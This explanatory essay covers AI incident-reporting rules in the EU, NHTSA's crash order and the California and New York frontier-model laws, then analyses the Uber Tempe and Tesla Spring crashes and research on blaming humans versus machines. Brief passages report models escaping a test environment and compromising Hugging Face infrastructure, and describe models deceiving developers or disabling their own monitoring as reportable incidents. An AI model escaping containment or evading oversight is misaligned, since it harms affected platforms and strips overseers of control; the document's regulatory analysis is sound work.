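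The regulation does not postpone Article 73 by name, but the article's reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the rules for classifying those systems apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, therefore dates the duty from 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

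Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which leaves a legal gap for models that the Commission fills with a code of practice and guidelines. The Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

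OpenAI used this channel in 2026, after its models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### A trigger that ignores cause

*Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applies to named manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems do the driving themselves, while Level 2 systems steer and control speed under a driver's constant supervision.

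NHTSA has amended the order three times. According to the Department of Transportation, the current version requires companies to report crashes in which the system was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The crash must also be serious enough, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital and an air bag deployment among the qualifying outcomes. Companies must report a crash that meets these criteria whether or not the system did anything wrong.

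Without the 30-second window, companies would have to report only crashes in which the system was on at impact. They could then leave out a crash in which the car handed control back to a startled driver one second earlier. But the rule also covers crashes in which a driver switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then carelessly hits a parked car.

Suppose a driverless taxi has been stopped at a red light for ten seconds when a van driver looking at his phone runs into the back of it. The taxi's passenger goes to hospital with a neck injury. The operator must report the crash because the automated system was engaged and someone needed hospital treatment. A human driver would also have stopped at the light, and the van would still have hit the taxi. Under the but-for test, the AI therefore did not cause the crash, unless one argues that without it the taxi would have been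 on a different street.

The software can still be at fault when an automated car is hit from behind. If the taxi had braked hard for a plastic bag just before the van hit it, the report might have looked almost the same, with a van driver following too closely and hitting an automated car. An analyst would need the taxi's speed and sensor records to tell the two crashes apart. This is a reason to require reports of both, because a company that could omit every crash it considered the other driver's fault might also omit the one involving the plastic bag.

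The Department of Transportation says the data is meant to help find common patterns in crashes, or systematic problems with particular vehicles or systems, that may reflect a safety defect. One rear-end collision is little evidence of a defect, but 50 taxis all struck from behind after braking for no visible reason would be worth investigating.

Raw crash totals don't show which company's AI fails more often. One operator might report 40 crashes, in 30 of which someone else hit its stationary taxi, while another reports 20, in 15 of which its own car drove into something. The first has twice as many reports but fewer crashes that suggest a fault in its software. It may also have driven ten times as far. To estimate how often the AI fails, a researcher would have to sort the crashes by cause and divide by distance, because the order's reporting trigger doesn't account for either.

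NHTSA has narrowed the order without adding a causal test. The Department of Transportation says the third amendment streamlined reporting to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. In May 2026 the agency sought approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to collect the reports for another three years, with modifications.

### Model behaviour and harm in California and New York

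California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
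- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour do not count.

Only the deception trigger can be met by a model's behavior alone, even if no one is hurt. Like NHTSA's order, it doesn't require harm to be traced to the AI, but a developer still has to judge what counts as deception and how much the risk has grown, which is far harder than checking whether a car was in automated mode. The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require that an event involving the model caused an injury.

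The law's catastrophic-risk trigger requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which the model materially contributed. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes harm by a model in combination with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute, so a developer that blamed an integration fault would have grounds for not reporting.

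These definitions leave out most of what incident databases collect. The triage case would not qualify even if the hospital had used a frontier model, because one man's collapse is not a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model. The theft of a model's weights would not qualify either until someone was injured. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting speculative dangers, but it also excludes many near misses that an authority could learn from before anyone is hurt.

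New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, legislators rewrote it largely in the language of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk. Their reporting requirements therefore exclude mostly the same events.

California's and New York's laws differ more on how certain a developer must be. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, while New York also requires one when the developer reasonably believes that it has. If engineers find logs suggesting that a model disabled its own monitoring, but cannot yet rule out a software fault, New York's wording gives them less latitude to delay reporting. The deadlines also differ. New York allows 72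 hours. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

New York will also accept reports from the public. These may help reveal injuries, which outsiders can see, but would probably do little to reveal that a model deceived its developer on the developer's own computers. According to Morrison Foerster, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer can provide all of this without explaining why the incident happened.

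### Who judges the cause

Under a causal test, the company with the most to lose decides first whether an incident must be reported. In the triage case, the vendor would examine its own model and decide whether the ranking was a malfunction, whether the nurse's error was foreseeable and whether a correct ranking would have saved the man. It could get any of these wrong in good faith, and a regulator who never received a report would have no reason to check. New York's "reasonable belief" and the EU's "reasonable likelihood" lower the standard of proof but leave the judgement with the company.

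The argument for a causal test is that authorities have limited time to review reports. The Commission gives a similar reason for reading the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights narrowly, which is that authorities might otherwise receive reports that need no action. A hospital's software may rank thousands of patients a week, and some will deteriorate whatever their ranking. Reporting every such case would make the few important reports hard to find.

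NHTSA's approach leaves less to the company's discretion because there is usually a record of whether a system was engaged. A regulator can check a log much more easily than a claim about what would have happened with different software. But the approach works partly because a car's automated mode is either on or off and a crash is hard to miss. Someone may act on a chatbot's advice weeks after reading it, and no law could sensibly require a report of every misfortune that happens to a recent user.

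There is little evidence on which design catches more real failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive analysis of when particular design choices are appropriate, and the EU's duty for high-risk systems has not yet produced any reports to compare with NHTSA's. Where a system keeps a clear record of its use and the harm is easy to see, it is probably better to require the report first and let someone other than the company decide the cause. A hospital regulator could, for example, require a report whenever a patient collapses in the waiting room within four hours of a low-priority ranking. The hospital would then have to report the triage case before anyone had agreed whether to blame the model, the nurse or the laboratory link. It would also have to report cases in which the model ranked a patient correctly and the patient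 collapsed anyway.

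## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which was still in development and had been driving for about 19 minutes. An employee, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NHTSA's order did not yet exist, but a rule like it would have required Uber to report the crash simply because the system was on. Investigators took 20 months to establish the cause, during which officials attributed the crash first to Herzberg, then to the operator, and then partly to Uber.

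### The first account

The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was probably not at fault. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, reported that she thought video from the car potentially shifted the blame to Herzberg. In *Police*, the local broadcaster KTAR's account of the same interview, Moir said any driver, human or computer, would have struggled to avoid the collision because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". She did not rule out charges against the operator.

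Moir was in effect applying the but-for test, under which the AI did not cause the crash if any driver would have had it too. But the footage she relied on was much darker than the street itself. When the police released the footage on 21 March, Fortune (2018) wrote that it raised new questions about her account.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that examines transport accidents, visited the site at the same time of night as the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they watched one police officer drive the crash car towards another, who stood on Herzberg's likely path in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the other officer from 637 feet away. An ordinary motorist would probably have noticed the officer later, because the driver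 in the test was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the NTSB also established that nothing had blocked the operator's view of Herzberg in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

Moir later said she regretted that her remarks had become part of the story, according to Voice Media Group's *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. Her remarks had already made international headlines. Early police statements can also mislead in the other direction, as they did after a 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas.

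The operator told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the driving system. The tablet's log showed no such use near the time of the crash. According to records the police obtained from streaming companies, a television show was playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. In June 2018, the Tempe police concluded that the crash had been entirely avoidable.

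### The last six seconds

Uber gave the NTSB the driving system's data, which let investigators reconstruct how the software had processed Herzberg at each moment. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary.

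| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
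| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right throughout. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted a little longer, the prediction was still wrong, because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would normally stay there. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

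The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from her movement alone, but only if it had continuously recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed Tempe's roads between crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered them, and it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for them.

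The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car did not brake then, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay called "action suppression". Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while Uber relied on the operator to take over, although the system did not alert her when the delay began.

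After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. By then, braking could not prevent the collision, so the alarm sounded, 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator looked up about a second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

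On the NTSB's figures, Uber's braking limits mattered at least as much as the one-second delay. The car was roughly 70 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began and could stop in about that distance at full braking force, so braking that hard immediately might just have saved her. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before it reached her.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

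Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. Engineers could therefore have resolved the conflict earlier.

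Uber also changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing between crosswalks. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim came from Uber's own simulation of a crash whose details it already knew, so it is better evidence of what had gone wrong than of how safe the new software was.

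If "the AI" means only the model, its unstable labels are the clearest failure. Uber's engineers designed the software around the model to discard past positions and delay braking, and the disabled Volvo braking was closer to an integration fault. All of these were failures of the AI system in the wide sense, which includes the operator.

### From findings to a probable cause

The NTSB sent specialists in roads, vehicles, human performance and data recorders. Uber, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation were formal parties to the investigation, which is how such investigations get data and technical help from organisations with a stake in the outcome. The investigators checked what they received where they could, for example by comparing Uber's record of the car's motion with Volvo's.

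They then ruled out possible causes. The operator had a valid licence and adequate training, and they found no evidence of fatigue. A police expert in drug impairment had seen no grounds for testing her. The car had no mechanical fault.

For the remaining factors, they considered what would have happened otherwise. Even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still rounding a bend. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight road and Herzberg was within a driver's normal field of view. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

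In November 2019, the board adopted 19 findings and a statement of probable cause, meaning the cause or causes that it judged best to explain the crash. The statement named "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture.
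- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

The NTSB included the software's failure to recognise Herzberg in its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have managed, but not in the probable cause or the contributing factors. It reasoned that developers should expect an experimental system to fail, so the safety of a road test depends on the safeguards around it. This reasoning is sensible for preventing future crashes, but it means that someone who classified the incident from the probable cause alone would record a human failure and no AI failure.

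By law, NTSB investigations do not determine liability, but the statement sounds like a verdict on the operator. It puts one person's "failure" first and describes everything else as contributing, and a short news story may have room only for the first part. The board's six recommendations, by contrast, all sought better management of tests rather than merely telling operators to pay attention. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of motor-vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

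Experience with ordinary crashes may have encouraged the focus on the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB told the Senate, in testimony about automated vehicles, that human error was directly linked to the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in the United States in 2018.

There are good reasons to list the operator first among the causes. She knew that Uber prohibited phones, and she would probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. On her first loop of the route that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch.

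The main reason for caution is automation complacency, the decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. The NTSB cited evidence of it from industrial monitoring, air traffic control and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less reliable. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times.

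The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But streaming a television show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, and the label does not establish how much of her behaviour was a free choice. Other operators' behaviour is better evidence that the problem went beyond her. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It checked the camera footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so it probably missed others.

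The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's footage. The company had rewarded her for her overall performance in late 2017. Around the same time, it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that Uber's decision to remove the second person was itself automation complacency, because everything had been going so well.

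### Which controls were missing

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method of accident analysis that does not end by naming a probable cause. It is based on her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, an accident happens when the people and machines that control a hazardous process do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works as designed. Each controller, from a regulator down to a piece of software, acts on a model of the process it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate.

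Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies this idea to a particular accident. The analyst identifies the hazard and the limits that should have contained it, and maps the controllers from top to bottom. For each controller, she examines what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. Finally, she looks for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or a change in staffing.

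The NTSB's facts are enough for a rough version of such an analysis. The software steered the car using a model of the road that often represented Herzberg as a stationary object. The operator's job was to correct the software, but it gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Camera footage could have shown her supervisors that she was not watching the road, but they rarely reviewed it. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. Such a process might have led officials to ask why one operator was enough.

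A CAST analyst would also study the phone use, but would ask why someone could stream television for a whole trip without anyone noticing. The NTSB investigated this too, and devoted much of its analysis to Uber's safety culture. The two approaches differ more in their conclusions. The NTSB names a probable cause, while Leveson opposes searching for a root or probable cause because people tend to stop looking once they have found one. But because CAST does not rank causes, it offers little help in deciding how much one person was to blame.

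### The operator and the company in court

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. A county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal charges while the operator's fate was still unknown (Awad and Levine, 2020). In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

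The evidence helps explain the difference. A prosecutor could use video and streaming records to show that Vasquez had not been watching the road. It would have been much harder to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Uber's staffing decisions and poor oversight amounted to a crime.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Such a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

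Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had working brakes and a clear view, and would have had time to stop if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, supervised her little, and made her the main safeguard against its software's mistakes. Uber may still have borne too little of the blame, even though she was guilty.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

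Awad and Levine tested whether people generally blame a human more than a machine when the two share control. They wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. A primary driver drives the car, and a secondary driver monitors and intervenes if necessary. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In one version, the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In the other, which resembles the Tempe crash, the primary driver fails to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to intervene.

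Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, human or machine, much more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more in all five studies.

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame for the human, in points |
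|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Stories with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The first two studies took place in 2017, so coverage of the Tempe crash cannot explain their results. But the effect is much smaller in the fifth study, which repeated the fourth with a representative sample and is therefore the best guide to Americans in general. Much of the drop probably reflects who took part. Awad and Levine warn that juries may excuse manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggest that federal rules should set safety standards instead. The fifth study's gap of 2.6 points is weak support for this, especially since its participants still gave the machine about 66 points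 out of 100.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average blame scores for each arrangement. In the first study, a human monitoring a machine driver, as in Tempe, received 72.7 points and the machine received 57.2. A human who monitored another human received 74.0, so having a machine as a partner did not increase the monitor's blame. The machine driver received more blame, about 68 points, when its monitor was also a machine. This differs from Elish's idea, because the machine escaped some blame without the human taking on more.

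Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a result closer to hers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but it was unclear which member was responsible. They assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI instead of a person.

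The standardised effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, from small to fairly large. Participants showed the same tendency when they imagined themselves as the human employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this tendency to a belief that AI has less autonomy than people. They did not preregister the studies. A lending team also has much longer to discuss a decision than a driver has to brake, so the result extends the car experiments but does not replicate them.

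Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people blame drivers of partially automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect someone to stay vigilant and take over immediately when the automation fails. That argument applies to Uber's test design, even though the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided this crash.

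People do not always favour the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, regardless of how difficult the situation was. They compared automated driving with human driving, while Awad and Levine examined a human and a machine sharing control. Both results can be true, because people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but less so when a human was supposed to catch its mistakes.

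In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their bank-hacking story, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out. When the instruction was only to make money and the one carrying it out decided to hack bank accounts, participants blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI. The implication for Tempe is not obvious, because the machine was driving but the human had the job of stopping it.

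Participants in these experiments could blame a machine, which a court cannot do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where that blame goes when the law excludes the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI, then divided it again after learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

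In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI. In the second, part of that fault often moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated the shift, and that range is too wide to show how large the problem is. The victims and users in the study also contributed to the harm in quite different ways from a pedestrian or a driver, so the result may not apply to car crashes.

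## The Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, 2021

The first official account of the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, wrongly suggested that the car's software was at fault, whereas the first official account of the Tempe crash three years earlier had leaned towards clearing the car.

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. The crash killed the owner, William Varner, 59, and his passenger, Everette Talbot, 69. Emergency crews found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. By Monday, news outlets were linking the deaths to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The NTSB eventually concluded that Varner had been driving and that Autopilot had been off.

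### The first 48 hours

Most of the early coverage relied on Mark Herman, a Harris County constable, who told a local television station that investigators were "100 percent certain" nobody had been in the driver's seat. According to the Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021), the investigators based this on the position of the bodies. In The New York Times' *2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say* (2021), Herman also cited witnesses and said the men's wives had watched them leave after talking about Autopilot. One man's brother-in-law, whose account Newser (2021) repeated, thought the owner might have climbed into the back after reversing out of his driveway.

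The bodies showed where the two men were once the fire was out, not necessarily where they were when the car hit the tree. Even an empty driver's seat would not have proved that Autopilot was on. Forbes' *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021) raises the far-fetched possibility that the owner thought the system was on and pushed the accelerator with a pole from the back seat, which would also have left the driver's seat empty.

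News outlets differed in how far they went beyond what Herman had said. The Associated Press wrote in its headline that "no one" was driving, but in its first sentence that it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system was in use. The New York Times used "driverless", which can mean either that nobody was in the driver's seat or that the car was driving itself. Newser wrote that the car had crashed "apparently while in autopilot mode". *US regulators probe deadly Tesla crash* (2021), from the German broadcaster DW, reported that police suspected Autopilot. The headline of *2 dead in fiery Tesla crash in Houston* (2021), from the North Carolina station WTVD, continues "officials believe car was in autopilot", but the story gives no source for that and reports only that officials believed nobody was driving.

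Tesla had disbanded its public relations team and did not answer The New York Times. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, then denied the Autopilot account, writing, "Data logs recovered so far show Autopilot was not enabled." He added that the owner had not bought the more advanced Full Self-Driving package and that Autopilot needed lane lines, which the street did not have.

Only Tesla could check the logs at that point, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. But any reporter could have checked the street for lane lines. Their absence did not quite settle whether Autopilot was in use because, as Forbes noted, Autopilot sometimes mistakes other things for lane lines. It was still better evidence than the position of the bodies.

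Later that month, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told investors that the steering wheel was deformed, so someone had probably been in the driver's seat. The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver's seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021) noted that this contradicted the police and that federal investigators were still at work.

Moravy also made a confusing remark about adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed but does not steer. In the version quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla claims deadly Texas car crash may have had passenger* (2021), cruise control "only accelerated to 30 miles per hour" over the distance to the crash site. He was probably describing a test with a similar car, because the NTSB's own road tests produced the same figure. Forbes took him to mean that cruise control had been on during the fatal trip and updated its article to say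 so.

### How investigators put the driver back in his seat

The fire destroyed the car's main data storage device and damaged a module that can record speed, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. Investigators took the module to a laboratory. In a preliminary report three weeks after the crash, the NTSB (2021) described footage from the owner's home security cameras. The footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and his passenger into the front passenger seat. The car moved slowly into the road, then accelerated out of view.

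He could in theory have changed seats once the car was out of view, but the car travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. Even at an average of 30 mph, that takes less than 13 seconds.

In October, after examining the steering wheel and data from the car's event data recorder, the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied at the time of the crash. An impact had bent the steering wheel, and the car had reached 67 mph in the five seconds before the crash. According to the final report, which CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash* summarised in February 2023, the driver's seat belt was fastened and the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity".

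The buckled belt alone would have been weak evidence that someone was in the driver's seat, because Forbes had already explained that a driver could buckle it before sitting down and then leave the seat. But that would not explain the bent steering wheel or the movements of the accelerator.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had moved into the back after the crash. His autopsy supports this. He died partly from smoke inhalation, so he must have been breathing after the fire began. According to Newser, investigators could not tell whether the doors would still have opened by hand.

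Investigators tested Autopilot's two functions, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer, in a similar car on the same street. They could not switch on Autosteer because the street had no lane lines. They could switch on cruise control, but it took the car to only about 30 mph. The NTSB, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash*, reasoned that cruise control had been off because the Model S had accelerated harder than cruise control could make it. The investigators also found no use of Autopilot at any time while this owner had the car, as Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters.

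This evidence is stronger than a finding that the logs showed nothing, because Tesla's data, the tests on the street and the recorder from the wreck all led to the same conclusion, and at least one of them was outside Tesla's control.

The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control his car, both of which it attributes to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. His blood alcohol was 0.151 grams per deciliter, almost twice the Texas limit of 0.08. The NTSB used the case to argue for more technology in cars, including systems that detect a drunk driver or help keep a car within the speed limit. Restricting Autopilot would not have helped, because the driver was pressing the accelerator himself.

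Under the but-for test, then, Autopilot did not cause the crash. It would count as a cause only if the men went out to try it and would otherwise have stayed at home. The evidence for that is a second-hand report of a conversation, and in WTVD's version the men had talked only about "the features on the car". Even if it were true, Autopilot would have been the reason for the trip, not the mechanism of the harm, and Atherton and McGregor already use that distinction to exclude cases from the AI Incident Database.

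### What a reporter can establish on the first day

On the first day, a reporter covering a crash usually has an official who has been to the scene, some relatives, and a company that either denies everything or does not reply. The reporter has no access to the event data recorder in the wreck. Attributing the account to officials is honest, but it shows only that they said it. The New York Times accurately reported what Herman said, and its readers still got a false account of the crash.

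Other details from Herman should have prompted some caution. He put the crash at 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after it happened. WTVD correctly reported that it happened just after 9 p.m. Herman also said the fire took four hours to put out, but according to Forbes, firefighters put it out quickly and then kept pouring water on the battery to keep it from reigniting. CBS News still repeated his account of the fire in a 2023 article that corrected what he had said about the driver.

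Herman expressed complete certainty about something his evidence could not establish. That doesn't mean he was careless about everything, or that reporters should have believed Tesla instead. But a reporter could have asked him how he knew that nobody had moved after the impact. The Forbes writer suggested the correct explanation, that someone had crawled out of the driver's seat, but set it aside because the accident reconstruction team had seen the scene and had "better information".

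The Associated Press handled the same material better. Its headline repeated Herman's mistaken claim that no one was in the driver's seat. But Herman was certain only about the seat, and the article treated whether the software was driving as a separate question, so it had much less to correct later.

### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

Defenders of the early coverage can point to Autopilot's record. NHTSA was already investigating nearly two dozen crashes in which drivers had used or may have used it, and the NTSB had said the year before that Autopilot's design let drivers avoid paying attention. Musk had also been promoting Autopilot's safety figures on Twitter the day of the crash, which was a reason not to take his denial on trust.

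Later findings made the general concern look better founded. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its ease of use encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should. Tesla filed a recall over those controls, which NHTSA said could lead to foreseeable inattention and avoidable crashes. In the Benavides case, a jury held Tesla partly liable for a death in another Autopilot crash.

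All of this justified asking whether Autopilot was on, but it did not show whether it was on in this crash, because a product's record is only evidence about a kind of event. The same is true of a *Consumer Reports* demonstration that The Verge and Fox Business both mentioned. The magazine's engineers showed that a Tesla on Autopilot would keep driving with nobody in the driver's seat.

Past crashes can settle little about a new one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that Autopilot was on in 20 of every 100 serious Tesla crashes. A reporter who knew nothing else about a crash could reasonably put the chance that Autopilot was on at one in five. That is high enough to investigate, but a headline blaming Autopilot would usually be wrong. Now suppose that only one of those 20 crashes happened on a street without lane lines, compared with 40 of the other 80. For a crash on such a street,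 the chance falls to one in 41.

An empty driver's seat would sharply raise the estimate again, since few people leave the seat while driving a car themselves. The case against Autopilot therefore depended almost entirely on Herman's claim that the seat was empty. The other facts of the crash suggested that Autopilot was not to blame.

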